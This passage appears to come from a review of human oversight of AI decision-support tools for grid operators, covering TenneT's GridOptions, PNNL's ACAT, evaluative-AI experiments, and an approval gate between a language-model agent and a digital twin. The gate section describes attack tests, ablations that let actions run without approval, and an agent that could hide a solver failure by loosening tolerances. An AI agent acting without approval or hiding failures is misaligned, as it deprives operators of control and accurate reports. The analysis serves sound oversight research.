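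Before measuring whether operators decide, an assessor needs to know at which points in the work they could. The Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021, is a method for writing this down. The analyst puts every step on a timeline, notes whether a person or a machine performs it, and marks it as a perception, a decision or an action. Each step also gets a cognitive level, from the physical equipment up to the operator's overall view of the situation. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, apply six levels to congestion:

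- *Physical*: where lines, transformers and breakers are, and their status.
- *Implementation*: a specific sequence of actions, with its practical limits.
- *Generic*: a reusable plan, such as a way of reconfiguring a substation.
- *Values*: performance indicators and trade-offs, such as safety against efficiency.
- *Goals*: what the operator wants to achieve, such as having a backup plan.
- *Frames*: what kind of situation this is, such as congestion or maintenance.

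The analyst can draw the sequence that the designers expect, record operators at work, and compare the two. A difference may reveal a flaw in the design. At TenneT, three operators carried out a few broad tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them. The recordings gave 20 steps:

| Step | What the operator does | Type | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides to analyse congestion for the next day | Decision | Frames |
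| 2 | Opens GridOptions | Action | Tool |
| 3 | Decides which day and version of the data to use | Decision | Values |
| 4 | Selects that data | Action | Physical |
| 5 | Looks at the overview of the default strategy | Perception | Generic |
| 6 | Identifies the congested hours | Decision | Values |
| 7 | Decides to see more detail | Decision | Values |
| 8 | Opens the detailed table of flows | Action | Tool |
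| 9 | Looks at specific grid elements | Perception | Physical |
| 10 | Compares how heavily they are loaded | Perception | Implementation |
| 11 | Decides that remedial actions are needed | Decision | Effect |
| 12 | Adds alternative strategies to the overview | Action | Tool |
| 13 | Looks at the alternatives | Perception | Generic |
| 14 | Identifies the best strategy | Decision | Values |
| 15 | Decides to see more detail | Decision | Values |
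| 16 | Opens the detailed table of flows | Action | Tool |
| 17 | Looks at specific grid elements | Perception | Physical |
| 18 | Compares how heavily they are loaded | Perception | Implementation |
| 19 | Opens the drawing of the substation | Action | Tool |
| 20 | Sees the exact switching actions | Perception | Physical |

The labels "Tool" and "Effect" are separate from the six levels. "Tool" marks a step that only changes what the screen displays. The default strategy in step 5 keeps all couplers closed all day, and operators prefer it whenever the grid can operate that way.

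The order of the steps matters for the operator's authority. Operators pick a strategy from a summary table in step 14 and open the detailed flows only in step 16. By then they are checking a choice they have already made, and may look for confirmation instead of problems. Step 4 also matters because it determines the data behind every later screen. An operator who selects an outdated forecast there could perform every later step correctly and still choose a poor strategy.

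Operators sometimes skipped steps 19 and 20 because they already knew which switches a strategy involved. This is sensible with a short, familiar list. But if the developers changed a switching action without renaming the strategy, an operator who skipped the drawing would miss the change.

The recorded sequence ends when the operator sees the switching actions, before anyone orders them. It also has no step in which the operator rejects every strategy, tests their own idea or checks the forecast against another source. An assessor can add these steps to the map before a trial and see whether any operator takes them.

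### The 2025 evaluation at TenneT

All eight people who used GridOptions at the time took part in the study. They were senior operators, and each took part individually in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 small tasks. The researchers recorded each task as a failure, a partial success with help, or a complete success without help.

Three of the eight operators then carried out the recorded tasks and filled in standard questionnaires on workload and usability. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the later measures. They chose the third, who had weaker results, to check whether familiarity made a difference.

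| Measure | Score from 0 to 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Match with the expected steps | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four of the eight operators completed every task without help. Two asked for help only with the substation drawings, and two needed it more often, but nobody failed a task. The drawings show operators exactly which switches will move, so difficulty with them matters more than difficulty with sorting a table, for example. In the trust questionnaire, the operators reported little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought the tools could help with the work.

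These results support the claim that TenneT's senior operators can use GridOptions and find it easy. Because all the users took part, the task success and trust scores describe the whole group. The workload score is much weaker evidence because it comes from three people, two of them chosen for their skill, doing a planning task without an emergency. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give different results.

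The evaluation cannot show whether operators would resist bad advice because, according to the paper, no test included a case where the AI gave a less ideal solution. An operator who accepted every proposal without thinking could have received the same scores. Task success measures whether operators can navigate the software. Consistency measures whether they take the same path as their colleagues, so an operator who stopped to check a distrusted figure elsewhere would have lowered the consistency score. The participants also made few mistakes, so the researchers could learn little about how operators recover from them.

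These limitations are acceptable in a usability study, and Viebahn and colleagues present theirs as a baseline for comparing future tools. They suggest testing less ideal solutions next. Ideally, a separate team would run that test, since the lead author also led the paper on the tool's development.

### The PNNL recommender of 2022

An engineer at PNNL turned down recommendations from ACAT, an early prototype. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) used ACAT in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* to try out a way of evaluating tools that recommend grid actions. When contingency analysis found a possible violation, ACAT used a neural network and a search algorithm to propose a sequence of corrective actions. Its developers had trained it on simulated cases from a single 118-node test grid.

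The methodology paper reports on one pilot participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper with the same design, also has one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and control room operating experience. The pandemic had made working operators hard to recruit.

The experiment took three partial days and began with training. The participant then solved seven scenarios, rated from easy to hard, both with and without ACAT, but never the same scenario twice in one day. One console represented the live grid, and the participant could test solutions on another first. A paper operations manual was always available.

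The researchers measured completion time, how much the participant changed the grid, and any remaining violations. They also recorded heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises. After each trial the participant rated workload and trust, and the researchers interviewed them about the tool.

ACAT had no statistically significant overall effect on how long the participant took, and in four of the seven scenarios the participant took longer with it than on the first attempt without it. In one scenario with a lost transformer, the time rose from 468 to 918 seconds. The solution found with ACAT changed the grid about half as much as the first one, and Wenskovitch and colleagues credit the tool for this. But the participant had already solved that scenario without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

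In five scenarios, the participant trusted ACAT less than the operating procedures. Average ratings ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. According to the interviews, one reason was that ACAT identified locations by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. Another was that ACAT proposed load shedding too often, and the participant managed every scenario without shedding load. The workload ratings barely differed between the two conditions, although the heart data suggested a higher workload with ACAT in several scenarios.

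Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the participant's avoidance of ACAT as disuse, their term for rejecting the capabilities of automation. This fits the scenarios where ACAT seems to have helped. But the participant was right to refuse when ACAT proposed disconnecting customers and a milder remedy existed. A low trust score doesn't distinguish these cases, because that would require knowing whether each recommendation was good. The researchers chose to study how the participant perceived the recommendations, not how accurate they were, so rates of over-reliance and under-reliance can't be calculated from the results.

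Two incidents are still instructive for anyone designing a trial. In one scenario with ACAT available, the participant found a solution on the study console that removed every violation. On the live console, they left out one of its steps, confident that fewer actions would be enough, and violations remained. A log of only the tested plan would not have shown this. In the hardest scenario, the simulator's contingency analysis failed to produce a solution, so the participant had only the manual and, in one of the trials, ACAT. Operators are most tempted to accept a recommendation in that situation, when they have also lost the usual means of checking it.

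### Evaluative AI as a remedy for over-reliance

ACAT gave one procedure for each problem, whereas GridOptions offers several strategies with figures on the merits of each. Viebahn and colleagues therefore call GridOptions a form of "evaluative AI" and claim that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two approaches to decision support using two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, and for and against any alternative you raise. Miller argues that most decision-support tools resemble Bluster. Their explanations justify only one answer, so they offer little help to a user who suspects that another would be better. Recommendations can also make people fixate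 on the recommended option, whereas experts use intuition to narrow down the options and then look for evidence for and against each.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. Operators have that time when they plan for the next day's congestion, but not when they must clear an overload in five minutes.

The first version of GridOptions also fell short of Prudence because operators could compare the listed strategies but could not use the tool to evaluate a switching action of their own. Viebahn and colleagues list interactive flow calculations as a possible extension. Until operators can test their own ideas, they get evidence only for the options the software lists, and a list of ten poor strategies could mislead them as easily as one poor recommendation.

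Three experiments have tested the approach, all with members of the public. In the most favourable one, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. A third saw only the evidence behind the hidden prediction. The researchers calculated how strongly a feature x of the house, such as its age, supports a price class h:

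weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

If a feature is twice as common among high-priced houses as among the others, its weight is log 2, which is positive and so supports "high". A feature that is less common among high-priced houses has a negative weight and counts against "high".

The AI predicted the wrong price for half of the 12 houses. For those houses, people who saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw evidence for all three prices. The second group also departed more often from correct predictions, in 24.4% of cases compared with 17.8%, but its answers were better overall and it took no longer. When the evidence pointed to the wrong price, many people followed the evidence. For one house, everyone in the second group who explained their reasoning chose the same wrong answer.

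Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool makes 100 proposals, 5 of them bad, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Showing them evidence instead of a recommendation would lead them to follow about one fewer bad proposal and reject about six more good ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, showing evidence is better only when the tool is wrong more than about 24% of the time. The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful on a grid, where following a bad switching plan might overload a line but rejecting a good one might only mean paying for redispatch. People would probably also behave differently with a tool that is usually right, so this calculation shows only what a TSO needs to find out about its own tool.

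*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against each answer. In the experiment, 375 people estimated whether four individuals earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence made the least accurate estimates on average, though the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation. Only 62.6% of them opened the evidence on both sides every time, and a busy operator may have even less patience for it.

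In the most recent experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested how much evidence people need before saying yes by asking 290 people whether a particular theme was present in word puzzles. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without AI help, but people who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those without AI, and explanations seemed to make this worse. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those working alone, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation.

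This suggests that operators using such a tool in a control room could make as many mistakes as before, but more of them could involve accepting actions they should have refused. Benk and Miller add that people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible, but these were members of the public, not professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds more generally that studies with lay participants may not show how a system's real users would rely on it.

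The evidence for evaluative AI is mixed, and none of it comes from grid operators. Nobody has measured whether GridOptions reduces over-reliance, so a TSO should test the claim that it does.

### TenneT's plans for teaming

GridOptions passes information in one direction, from the software to the operator. TenneT has since designed a version in which operators can also change what the software searches for. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) began with two control-room sessions in which senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time but a poor forecast, while in real time the problem is clear but urgent.

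The researchers used the Joint Control Framework to design a different way of working for each situation.

| When | What the operator does | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time, after an outage | Limits the search to one region and sets a time limit | Calculates remedies within those limits | One plan to carry out |
| Later the same day | Fixes part of a promising strategy and asks for additions to it | Recalculates around the fixed part | Several plans that build on each other |
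| A day ahead | Picks forecasts that disagree and looks for a strategy that suits them all | Tests the strategies for one forecast against another | Plans for different kinds of weather |

In the same-day example, the operator notices that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective strategies. They keep it in the plan, ask the AI to find a second change to remove the remaining congestion, and repeat the process until the plan covers the likely range of forecasts. In the day-ahead example, the operator finds a plan that works for two different forecasts, then decides to wait because no one has to switch anything yet.

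This would strengthen effective authority by making it easier for operators to change a proposal, but it would also let their mistakes into the calculation. If an operator limits the search to the wrong region, every option returned will share that error, and the AI's answer may look like independent confirmation of the operator's first guess.

The design also gives the AI more of the monitoring. Once operators adopt a same-day plan, they set the software to recalculate it with each new forecast and to alert them when conditions exceed the plan's limits. This frees them for other work, but an operator who waits for the alert may miss a problem that the software fails to detect. The real-time example sets a time limit of under five minutes. A calculation that took all of that time would use up the whole period that PJM's manual allows for a flow above the load dump rating.

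Koster and colleagues built a prototype screen that shows expected congestion, the strategies the operator has saved, and the calculations the operator has requested. They do not report testing it with operators.

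## Putting an approval gate between a language-model agent and a digital twin

GridOptions and ACAT could only propose actions. An AI agent can also call tools that have effects, such as starting another program or sending a notification, and a TSO that wants operators to decide on those calls needs an approval gate. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype with such a gate and reports about two thousand test runs in which no action bypassed it. The results support the operator's formal authority over a few functions of the digital twin, but they contain no evidence about effective authority because a test program gave all the approvals.

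### From a question to an audit record

The prototype's digital twin represents the Greek transmission grid with 35 nodes, 46 lines and 20 loads. Its data come from the Greek TSO, a public platform run by ENTSO-E and a weather service. The operator types questions into a dashboard, and a language model identifies which tools could answer them. A governance layer, which is conventional software with fixed rules, sits between the model and the twin. The model can reach the twin and its databases only through this layer.

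Suppose an operator asks what would happen at 18:00 if two particular lines were out of service. The request goes through eight steps:

1. *Structured call.* The model turns the question into a short structured text that names a tool, here the line-outage simulation, and its arguments, the two lines and the hour. It may produce only a tool call or a final answer. The layer treats both as data and never runs them as program code.
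2. *Whitelist.* The layer looks for the tool in a list of nine permitted tools and rejects any other name.
3. *Argument check.* The layer compares the arguments with a description of what the tool accepts. An impossible date fails here, before anything runs.
4. *Approval.* The developers have marked three of the nine tools as having side effects, and the line-outage simulation is one of them. The layer therefore stops, creates an approval token and shows the operator a prompt.
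5. *Execution.* Once the operator approves, the twin calculates the flows with both lines removed.
6. *Summary.* A conventional program reduces the results to a few facts, such as the number of limit violations and the worst-affected line. It gives each fact a label, such as F1, and stores its unit, its time and the tool that produced it.
7. *Rendered numbers.* The model writes the answer with labels where the numbers belong, and the layer fills in the values. If the model types a number itself or uses a label that doesn't exist, the layer withholds the answer and shows the summary instead.
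8. *Audit record.* The layer stores every call with its arguments, its result and any approval, refusal or expiry.

The token in step 4 permits one action. The layer ties it to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments. If the operator approves a simulation of lines 12 and 17, nobody can use that approval to simulate line 20 or to start a forecast. The token works only once, even if two requests arrive with it at the same moment, and it expires after five minutes by default. The operator approves with a button, so the model never has to interpret a remark such as "fine, go on" as permission.

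These checks take about 12 milliseconds of a response time of roughly two seconds, so they use almost none of the operator's time budget.

The gate covers only the tools the developers have marked. A second simulation, of the grid's state at a given hour, runs without approval because the layer requests it without storing the result. When an operator starts the same simulation from the dashboard, it can write notification records. A small change to how a tool stores its results could therefore give it side effects without changing its name or place in the list. An assessor should review the list of marked tools after every software update.

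### Four rules, and the tests with and without them

Mylonas and colleagues set four rules that must hold on every run:

- Only whitelisted tools run.
- No request exceeds its step budget, which is five by default.
- No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results shown to the operator comes from the twin's output or from the checked arguments.

The researchers tested the system with 118 tasks. Sixty-two are ordinary questions about measurements, notifications, the network's layout and simulated flows. Another 12 are requests for an action that needs approval, and the rest involve malformed requests, missing data, failing services or attacks. Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small language model running on the researchers' own computer, completed the set five times, for 590 runs in total. A scoring program compared each run with the audit record, so the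 results do not depend on the model's account of what it did.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that broke a rule | 0 of 590 |
| Tasks completed | 553 of 590 (93.7%) |
| Ordinary questions with the right tool and arguments | 299 of 310 (96.5%) |
| Runs needing approval in which the gate worked correctly | 75 of 75 |
| Ordinary approval runs with the arguments the operator had asked for | 57 of 60 |

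The attacks were attempts to manipulate the system through the operator's requests, the data or failing services. None of the 70 runs produced a forbidden action.

The researchers also ran the set three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, and no rules were broken. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the accuracy of tool selection but again caused no violations. A TSO could therefore replace the language model without weakening the gate, but it would have to measure answer accuracy again.

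The researchers switched off one protection at a time and repeated the relevant tasks, because a record without violations would mean little if the model had never tried anything the layer forbids.

| Protection removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval gate | All 45 runs that needed approval executed the action without it |
| Argument check | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| Whitelist | All 9 calls to unlisted tools got past the check |
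| Step budget | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, one of them with 14 calls |
| The entire layer | All 45 actions ran without approval, and only 107 of 273 answers had full support for their numbers |

The tasks asked for the 45 unauthorised actions, and without the gate there was no approval step to wait for, so these actions are not evidence that the model defied anyone. They do show that the model did not stop to ask for permission of its own accord, and that the gate had real attempts to block. In the whitelist test, the nine unlisted calls failed afterwards because the model had named tools that did not exist, but a harmless hidden tool that the researchers had installed as a test did run.

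Removing the entire layer changed several things at once, including the model's instructions and the form of the data it received. When the researchers removed only the summaries and the check on numbers, unsupported figures reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs. The much worse result without any layer therefore comes from all the changes combined.

In another test, the researchers kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple program that picks a tool by fixed rules. Again, there were no rule violations. The program failed every multi-step task because it can choose only one tool per request, but it completed 144 of 150 runs with single-step questions (96%). The language model completed 235 of 250 such runs (94%) in the main series. The comparison favours the simple program, since the researchers generated the questions from templates and real operators would phrase them less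 predictably. Still, a TSO that wants answers to a short list of standard questions could use a menu instead and have no language model to supervise.

### What 75 clean runs can show

Seventy-five runs without a violation do not prove that the gate always works. If it failed once in every 100 approval requests, the chance of seeing no failure in 75 independent runs would still be 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%.

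To find out what the record does rule out, call the gate's true rate of correct operation p. The probability of n clean runs in a row is pⁿ. Mylonas and colleagues look for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 75, this gives 0.961. If the gate worked correctly less than about 96% of the time, the probability of 75 tests without a failure would have been below 5%. The tests are therefore still compatible with the gate failing on about one request in 25. This rate is approximately 3/n, which gives 4% here.

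| Clean runs | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 75 runs that needed approval, with the main model | 96.1% |
| 180 runs that needed approval, with four models | 98.4% |
| 590 runs of all kinds, with the main model | 99.5% |
| 1,416 runs of all kinds, with four models | 99.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the last of these figures, but most of the 1,416 runs contained no request that needed approval, so the 180 runs are better evidence about the approval gate. To support a claim of 99.9%, a TSO would need 2,995 approval runs without a failure.

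Even the 96% bound holds only if the runs were independent, and they were not. The 75 runs were 15 tasks repeated five times each, with the model set to give the same output to the same input as far as possible. Counting each task only once would lower the bound to about 82%. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge this and say their bounds describe this fixed set of tasks under the tested conditions.

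A statistical bound is also an odd measure for a gate made of fixed code. Such a gate usually fails every time in some situation its developers overlooked, for example when a server restarts between approval and execution, rather than at random in one case out of 25. Repeating the same 15 tasks a thousand times would not reveal that kind of flaw. The researchers did test expired and reused tokens, which is more informative than repeating the normal case, but they treat the layer as trustworthy and have not formally verified it. Their code is public, so a TSO can have its own engineers look for a way around the gate. The TSO should also check whether the tools in its own installation accept calls from outside the chat window, because a gate there cannot stop a program that contacts the twin directly.

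### Approvals without an operator

In the approval tests, the program that ran the benchmark also acted as the operator. It received the proposal, approved it and checked that the action ran. This is a sound way to test the token, but the tests did not include a human operator who might doubt a proposal, be distracted or have a reason to refuse.

In three runs, the task asked for a simulation with two lines out of service, but the model's proposal named only one. A person would have had to notice the omission. The gate held the proposal exactly as the model had made it, and the scoring program correctly recorded that the gate had worked but the action was wrong. The token guarantees that the twin runs what the operator approved, but the operator still has to check that the proposal matches what they asked for.

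An operator who missed the omission would get accurate results for the wrong case. The grid might withstand the loss of either line alone and still overload when both are out. With switching actions, an agent that dropped a step from a plan, as PNNL's participant did, could leave violations on the live grid with a valid approval on record.

The content of the approval prompt is therefore as important as the content of the token. The layer should display the stored arguments themselves, for example "1 line: 12", next to the operator's original request. If it displayed a description written by the language model instead, the description could mention both lines while the stored call contained only one, and the operator would approve something other than what they had read.

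The three gated tools are the line-outage simulation and two functions that start a forecast. None of them opens a breaker or changes a power station's output. Mylonas and colleagues count as a side effect anything that can modify the system's state, trigger notifications or start an external process, and by that definition it makes sense to gate these three. Yet a TSO could reasonably let an agent run extra studies without asking. If it gates them and later adds a switching tool with the same approval prompt, operators may approve switching requests out of habit, without checking them.

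A gate for switching would also need features that a gate for simulations can do without:

- *The state of the grid.* The token records who approved which action, but nothing about the condition of the grid at the time. A line may trip during the token's five minutes and make the approved action harmful. The layer should simulate the action again just before executing it, and cancel the approval if the result has changed.
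- *A second operator.* A token tied to the first operator is useless to a colleague who takes over an unanswered request, so the layer has to issue a new one and record both.
- *A way back.* Nobody has to undo a simulation. Before approving a switching action, the operator needs to know whether they can reverse it and how long that would take.

### Correct numbers for the wrong question

In 11 of the 310 runs with ordinary questions, the model chose the wrong source or argument.

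| Error | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | 5 | The forecast of generation instead of the forecast of load |
| Wrong hour | 3 | A simulation of the neighbouring hour |
| Wrong day | 2 | A period that starts on the neighbouring day |
| Wrong count | 1 | The default number of notifications instead of the latest three |

The number rule held in all 11 runs because every figure came from the twin, but the figures were the answer to a different question. In one case, an operator asking about wind power would have received the figures for solar power.

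Mylonas and colleagues argue that the operator can spot such errors by comparing the request with the answer, which lists the variable, the time, the tool and its arguments. They add that a wrong reading cannot trigger an action, because tools with side effects require approval.

The first argument depends on the operator reading the source line every time. That is difficult when about 96 answers in 100 are right and the wrong ones look plausible. A country's total generation and total load are often similar, so confusing the two might produce a figure that raises no suspicion. At the benchmark's error rate, an operator who asked 40 questions in a shift would get one or two wrong readings, though the rate with real questions could be higher or lower.

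The second argument is true of the software but not of the control room. If the screen shows data for a different hour, an operator may wrongly believe that wind output will rise at 18:00 and order a redispatch by telephone. That order does not pass through the gate, because it comes from a person with full authority to give it. For a tool that mostly answers questions, this is probably a more important route to a bad decision than an unauthorised action.

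By the researchers' count, getting a result from the dashboard takes five to eight steps, such as opening a panel, selecting a source and entering the parameters, whereas the assistant needs one typed request. But the model made its mistakes at two of these steps, selecting the source and entering the hour. An operator who types a request therefore has to check which data the model used, which they don't need to do when they select "wind" from a menu themselves. A fair comparison would add the time for this check to the assistant's total. The researchers plan to measure time and errors with operators.

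They also plan for the layer to keep a list of easily confused sources and ask the operator to choose between them before it retrieves anything. This would help with the five source errors but not with the wrong hours and days. For those, the screen could show the interpreted request ("wind, forecast, Tuesday, 18:00") in large type above the answer.

The number rule has two further limits. First, it covers only figures, and the language model still writes the sentences around them. An answer could call the grid "comfortably secure" next to a correct voltage that lies just inside its limit, and the layer would let it through. Second, the numbers are only as accurate as the twin that produces them. To build the state of the grid for a given hour, the prototype divides the measured national load equally among its 20 loads, whether a load stands for a large city or a rural district. It divides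 the output of each type of generation in the same way. The flows on individual lines may therefore differ considerably from the real ones. This hardly matters for a test of the layer, but an operator deciding on a remedial action would need a twin that starts from the state estimator's result.

The layer reports an absent measurement as missing instead of treating it as zero, and if a calculation fails to converge, it reports that no assessment is available. A less carefully designed program might instead report zero violations, which an operator could easily mistake for good news.

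### Human approval in four other systems

Mylonas and colleagues compare their system with seven others, and only theirs gets a full "yes" for human involvement. They stress that a system may have an approval step even if its publication does not report one. Their criterion is also narrow, because it requires a person to unlock at least one class of actions. A system that can't act at all therefore cannot meet it, even if it leaves every decision on the grid to the operator.

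eGridGPT is close to that case. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, present it as a concept from the US laboratory then called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. In an 11-step workflow, the operator asks a question, a language model generates suggestions and a digital twin simulates them. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failure of communications, and have the suggestions tested again. The software removes those that could cause serious disruption and presents the rest, and in the last step the operator decides. Choi and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement: eGridGPT is not legally accountable, and it is unable to implement its suggestions automatically.

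This leaves more to operators than a gate on three tools does, because they have to carry out each action themselves. They can also add a complication to test a doubt before they decide, which could support effective authority. But they see only the suggestions that pass the filter, and they would need access to the rejected ones to judge whether it works. There is no evidence from operators for any of this. The report's one result is that the language model took about a minute to match equipment names between two grid models, a task that usually takes staff several weeks.

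The protection also depends on eGridGPT remaining unable to act. In his slides, Kroposki, a co-author of the eGridGPT report, describes the next step as a "fully automated" combination of the digital twin and eGridGPT, and lists automation in emergencies among the functions of a future control room. This does not necessarily mean that the software will operate breakers. If it does, the TSO will need a gate that enforces the operator's decision, because a workflow diagram that ends with that decision will no longer be enough.

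In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in which several agents calculate the cheapest secure dispatch and run contingency analysis. The user types a request, such as raising the load at one node to 50 MW, and the agents change the model, solve it again, check the result and explain it. As in the Greek prototype, the numbers come from stored results. The cycle they describe has no step for user approval between the request and the calculation. There is little reason to have one for studies on standard test grids, which they used to evaluate GridMind.

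When a calculation fails its checks, the agent may automatically loosen the solver's tolerances, try another algorithm or ask the user to clarify. An unsolved contingency can be a warning of voltage collapse, and a control room operator could lose that warning if the agent then finds a solution without reporting the failure. A TSO could require the agent to report the first failure along with the final result.

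In *X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025), a language model divides a request into tasks, and an action layer autonomously selects and runs the tools for each one. The language model also judges whether a task is complete. People give feedback before the system is used, when the developers refine its instructions. One group of tools can edit the grid model, for instance by changing voltage limits or removing a line, and all groups can save a case. This is harmless on a private copy, but on a twin shared by the whole control room, an unapproved change to a voltage limit would affect every later study, including the one an operator runs to check the agent. Under the Greek prototype's definition, such an edit modifies the system's state and would need approval.

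*PowerChain* (Badmus, Sang and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in leaving people out of individual runs. The system is built for local distribution grids, where small utilities often lack the staff for detailed studies. The paper states that it can solve unfamiliar tasks "without human-in-the-loop". Experts contribute beforehand, by writing and checking example workflows that the language model imitates. During a run, a verifier executes the proposed sequence of tools and sends it back for correction if a tool reports an error. Badmus and colleagues note that a new task has no expert workflow to compare against, so the tools' error messages have to serve as verification. A workflow that retrieves data for the wrong hour would pass, because it would not trigger an error message.

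| System | What a person does | Enforced approval of an action |
|---|---|---|
| Greek prototype | Asks the question and approves three kinds of tool call | Yes |
| eGridGPT | Asks, adds scenarios, makes the final decision and carries it out | None described, and the software cannot act on the grid |
| GridMind | Asks and may have to clarify | None described |
| X-GridAgent | Asks, and gives feedback during development | None described |
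| PowerChain | Asks, and experts write examples beforehand | None, by design |

All five involve people in some way, so a TSO learns little from the phrase "human in the loop" in a supplier's brochure. It could refer to an engineer who wrote examples a year ago or to an operator who can stop a particular action now. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems and three other engineering fields and finds that inadequate human oversight is a recurring gap in all four.

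An assessor can ask the supplier what a successful call to each of the agent's tools changes outside the agent's workspace. If nothing changes, the operator mainly needs a quick way to check the answer. If the call alters a shared model, sends a message or moves equipment, the supplier should be able to show in a live test that the gate blocks the call when there is no approval, when the approval has expired, and when an operator gave the approval for something else.

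## Measuring whether operators still make the decisions

An approval log records that an operator accepted a proposal, but not whether the operator evaluated it first. To find that out, an assessor has to know which proposals were right. This usually means running prepared cases in a simulator and counting how many wrong proposals operators accept. Questionnaires about workload and trust are easier to collect, but operators who have stopped making decisions can give the same answers as operators the tool supports well.

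### Accepting and rejecting advice

Suppose operators at an imaginary TSO receive 200 recommendations in a simulator, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 183 | 17 | 200 |

An assessor can calculate four measures from this table:

- *False acceptance rate*: the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, 12 of 20 or 60%. This measures over-reliance.
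- *False rejection rate*: the share of right recommendations that they reject, 9 of 180 or 5%. This measures under-reliance.
- *Override rate*: the share of all recommendations that they reject, 17 of 200 or 8.5%.
- *Team accuracy*: the share of cases that end in a right action, whoever thought of it.

Operators accept 60% of the wrong advice, yet a supplier might present the override rate of 8.5% as proof that they think for themselves. Because nine in ten recommendations are right, the override rate mostly reflects how operators treat good advice. The agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the system's advice (here 91.5%), has the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this measure in eight of the 22 studies it reviewed.

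A score that combines results for right and wrong advice can also hide a failure to get better at rejecting wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on whether participants saw the advice as a whole or in parts. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

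Team accuracy depends on what operators do after rejecting the tool's advice. If they always act wrongly after rejecting right advice and rightly after rejecting wrong advice, the team is right in 171 + 8 = 179 cases, or 89.5%, compared with 90% for the tool alone. But an operator who rejects a good switching plan may find another that works just as well, and one who rejects a bad plan may replace it with something worse. Team accuracy could range from 85.5% to 94% depending on how the 17 rejections turn out, so the assessor has to check how each case ended.

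The comparison with the tool alone matters because oversight should improve results. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The imaginary operators reduce wrong actions from 20 to 12 but also make nine needless rejections. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the operators make the result slightly worse, but they improve it if accepting wrong advice is more than 9/8 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. They probably improve it on a grid, where a wrong action usually does more harm than a needless rejection.

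It isn't always obvious which recommendations are right, because there is more than one way to remove a violation. Wenskovitch and colleagues call this a major challenge, so they scored the state of the grid after the operator had acted. Their "system penalty" adds up how far each component is outside its limits, and their "action penalty" the switching operations and changes in generation. An assessor can use such scores to set a standard before the trial, for example that a right action removes every violation without shedding load.

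Some cases don't fit the table. An operator who changes a redispatch from 150 MW to 100 MW has neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, so edited proposals need a separate column. If the tool fails to report a problem, there is no recommendation to accept. Operators who also miss the problem are over-relying on the tool, but the false acceptance rate doesn't include them.

### Telling wrong advice from right advice

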